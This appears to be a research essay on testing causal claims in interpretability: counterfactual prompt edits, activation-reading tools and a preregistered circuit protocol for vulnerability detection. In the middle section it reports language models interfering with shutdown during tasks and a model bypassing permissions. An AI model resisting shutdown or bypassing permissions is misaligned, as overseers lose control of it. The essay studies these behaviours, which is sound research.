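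Some claims about behavior can't be checked against labels. If someone says that a model broke a rule "because it wanted to avoid being replaced", researchers can count how often it broke the rule, but no dataset records its motive. If the claim is right, though, the behavior should change in predictable ways when the situation changes. Researchers can test this with a counterfactual prompt, which changes the suspected cause and leaves everything else the same.

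Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this process in a system called CHIVE. The system samples 30 responses to each prompt, and an AI agent looks for something unexpected in them. The agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt each time and measuring how often the behavior still occurs. Another model judges how well the results support the proposed explanation.

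In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a function called `randomNum(max, min)`, giving the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`. The model had probably relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

Karvonen and colleagues used such experiments to test three interpretability tools. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and predicted whether a specific edit would change the target model's behavior. In some runs it could use a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. None of the tools improved its predictions, and the result held for two target models and predictors from three model families.

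The tools usually detected both the edited feature and the behavior, but rarely the connection between them. For edits that changed the behavior, descriptions from the natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6 percent of cases. The predictor had to guess the connection from concepts that appeared near each other.

This result doesn't count against ablation or patching, because Karvonen and colleagues allowed the tools only to read activations. The behaviors were also fairly simple, and the same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests on models fine-tuned to hide a quirk. But the result does matter for claims about a model's motives. Karvonen, Ong and two colleagues work at Anthropic or in its fellowship program, and the company uses such tools to evaluate its own models. One example they give is the claim that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate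 strategy". This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions had it considered the strategy illegitimate. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims from these tools as suggestive evidence until an experiment confirms them.

Counterfactual prompts can help test whether apparent self-preservation is real. Some language models interfered with a shutdown while they were working on a task, which looked like a wish to survive. When researchers made it clearer that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task, the interference disappeared in their tests. This suggests the models had mainly been trying to finish the task, though they could still have a weaker preference for staying on. A later and much larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, also found that the behavior depended on how strong and clear the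 shutdown instruction was.

A study that names a motive should specify at least two edits in advance. One should stop the behavior if the motive is right, and another should stop it only if a simpler explanation is right. If neither has the expected effect, the study should report how often the behavior occurs and leave out the motive. A circuit search could still start from the behavior, such as interfering with a shutdown, without assuming why the model does it.

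### A protocol for a vulnerability study

Suppose researchers want to claim that a circuit in a 2-billion-parameter model detects vulnerabilities in C functions. They could use three sets of paired vulnerable and patched functions.

| Set | Contents | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Ordinary pairs from PrimeVul | 1,000 pairs | Choose the prompt and find the circuit |
| Test | PrimeVul pairs from other projects; the fix lengthened half of the functions and shortened the other half | 500 pairs | Check the behavior, then the circuit |
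| Shifted | Template functions like `greet`, with the length check before the copy in one version and after it in the other | 500 pairs | Check the behavior, then the circuit |

Balancing the test set lowers the score of the rule "the shorter version is vulnerable" from about 86 percent to 50. In PrimeVul's test pairs, the fix shortened about 11 percent of the functions, so if the rest of the dataset is similar, it contains around 620 such pairs, more than the 250 needed here. In the shifted set, neither length nor word counts distinguish the versions.

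The researchers confirm the test labels by running the code. They also add any outside code that the flaw depends on to both versions of the prompt. The study then proceeds in this order:

1. Write down the claim, the pass rules and the reasons for excluding any function.
2. Try up to 20 prompts on the discovery set and keep the best one. If no prompt gives more correct pairs than reversed ones, stop.
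3. Train the trivial classifiers on the discovery set.
4. Run the model and the classifiers once on the test set, on a rewritten copy of it and on the shifted set. If the model fails the gate, stop.
5. Search for a circuit on the discovery set, using two methods and several resamples of the data. Choose one circuit and make no further changes to it.
6. Test that circuit once on the same three sets.

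For the gate, let L be the logit of "vulnerable" minus the logit of "safe". The measure of the behavior is the average, over all pairs, of

L(vulnerable version) − L(patched version)

A preference for one answer that is equally strong on every function cancels out, so answer bias can't pass for detection.

The model passes if it meets three conditions on all three sets:

- Correct pairs outnumber reversed pairs, and the 95 percent interval for the difference excludes zero.
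- The average logit gap is positive and at least ten standard errors from zero.
- The model gives the vulnerable version the higher L in more pairs than the best trivial classifier orders correctly, and the 95 percent interval for the difference excludes zero.

With 500 pairs, a gap of ten standard errors means the vulnerable version gets the higher L in about 67 percent of pairs, if the gaps follow a normal distribution. If a model gives different answers to the two versions in 20 percent of pairs, the percentage of correct pairs minus the percentage of reversed pairs has a margin of error of about ±4 points. A weaker behavior would pass with a larger test set, which would measure the gap more precisely.

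Most small models would probably fail the behavioral test, judging by the near-chance results that Cichoń and Dmitruk got from six open models. A researcher who gets such a result can report it, then study the model's answer bias or switch to a narrower behavior and test for that first.

A model that passes still needs a circuit that meets the following rules on each set.

| Rule for the circuit | Threshold | Origin |
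|---|---|---|
| It is more faithful than random circuits of the same size | Better than 96 of 100 | Shi and colleagues |
| Ablating it reduces the gap more than ablating random sets of the same size and type | More than 96 of 100 | Matched sets from Li and Subramani; threshold from Shi and colleagues |
| Ablating it does little other damage | Accuracy on "does this function contain a loop?" falls no more than with the median random set | Idea from *When Circuits Are Too Broad*; threshold new |
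| It reproduces the model's errors as well as its correct answers | Better than 96 of 100 random circuits on each | New |
| Its stability is known | No threshold; report the overlap between resamples and between methods | Méloux and colleagues; second method from *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* |

The idea of withholding a verdict when the behavior is absent comes from Masiak and colleagues. The conditions for this gate, the set sizes and the limit of 20 prompts are new.

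The stopping rule matters because repeated testing raises the false positive rate. If there is no real effect and researchers test at the 5 percent significance level after each of five equal batches, stopping as soon as a result is significant, they will get a false positive about 14 percent of the time. In this protocol, researchers open the test and shifted sets only once to check the behavior, and a new prompt requires new pairs. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) offers an alternative for causal claims about circuits, an "anytime-valid" evaluation that remains valid however often researchers look at the results.

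If the model passes on the test set but fails on the shifted set, the researchers could say that it distinguishes vulnerable from patched versions of PrimeVul functions, but not that it recognizes whether a check comes early enough to protect a copy. If the model passes on every set but the circuit fails, they have shown that the behavior is real, but its mechanism remains unknown.

### Cost

These checks take time and money, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* says its own five-part evaluation of interpretability methods may be too expensive for large studies. But the behavioral part is cheap. The gate requires 3,000 answers from a small model, and confirming 500 labels would cost around $840 at the VulValidate audit's price per function.

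The random comparisons need more computing. Running 100 random circuits on 3,000 functions takes 300,000 runs of the model, and the matched ablations take another 300,000. But researchers run these only if the model passes the gate, so a gate may well reduce the total computing needed.

Counterfactual prompts are affordable too. A complete CHIVE investigation cost $1 to $2 with Claude Opus, and cheaper models ran successful ones for less than a tenth of that.

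### Exploratory work

A strict requirement could discourage researchers from looking at a model until they have a polished test. That would be a loss, since many good ideas begin with an odd activation or an unplanned ablation. Lan and colleagues also worry about stifling creativity and recommend minimal guidelines as "guides, not doctrines".

A study needs to show that the model can do a task only if it claims to have found the circuit for that task. Researchers can still explore any model and report that "this component affects this output", which doesn't require the model to be accurate. They can also study information in the activations that doesn't show up in the model's answers, as long as they describe it as a representation. Problems start when an exploratory result gets a name like "vulnerability detection circuit" and later researchers treat the model's ability to detect vulnerabilities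 as established.

### Arbitrary thresholds

The choice of ten standard errors rather than eight is somewhat arbitrary, and so are existing thresholds. Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as changing a behavior if its rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moves by at most 15. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses CHIVE with cutoffs of 50 and 10 points and only 10 responses per prompt.

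When both rates are near 50 percent, the difference between two sets of 30 responses has a margin of error of about ±25 points. With 10 responses per set, the margin is about ±44 points. A measured change of 50 points is therefore unlikely to be noise at either sample size. But with 10 responses per set, a real change of 25 points would be measured as 10 or less nearly 30 percent of the time, so "no change" is a much weaker finding.

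Choices made during the circuit search may be a bigger problem than the thresholds. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether two analysts with the same model and tool would reach the same conclusion if they chose different but defensible settings. It varied seven choices, all taken from published work. Even when every analysis used the same metric, the conclusion changed 59.4 percent of the time. Holding the circuit's size fixed and leaving size out of the conclusion reduced this to 27.1 percent. The circuits had a median overlap of 4 percent.

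Behavioral scores also depend on researchers' choices, as with the different IOI scores for GPT-2 small. Fixing the rules in advance prevents researchers from picking a threshold because their result passes it. They should also publish the underlying numbers, so that a reader who prefers a threshold of eight standard errors can apply it instead.

### Finding a behavior from the inside

Internal evidence could lead researchers to a behavior that nobody would have thought to test. For example, if an activation suggests that a model treats some functions as test code, it would be foolish to ignore that evidence because no benchmark measures the behavior.

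It is less clear how often this happens. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases where researchers used a natural-language autoencoder to explain strange behavior. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data contained translated prompts with untranslated replies. In all four cases, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behavior alone. Four cases are too few to show that such tools are unnecessary, and a correct guess is easier to recognize once someone knows the answer. The cases also began with behavior people had already noticed, so they provide little evidence about finding new behaviors.

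Researchers who follow such a clue can still check the behavior before they search for a circuit. In the test-code example, they could add a comment containing "unit test" to vulnerable functions, add a neutral comment of the same length to copies of those functions, and see whether the model calls the first group safe more often. They need new prompts for this, because the ones that revealed the activation already fit the hypothesis.
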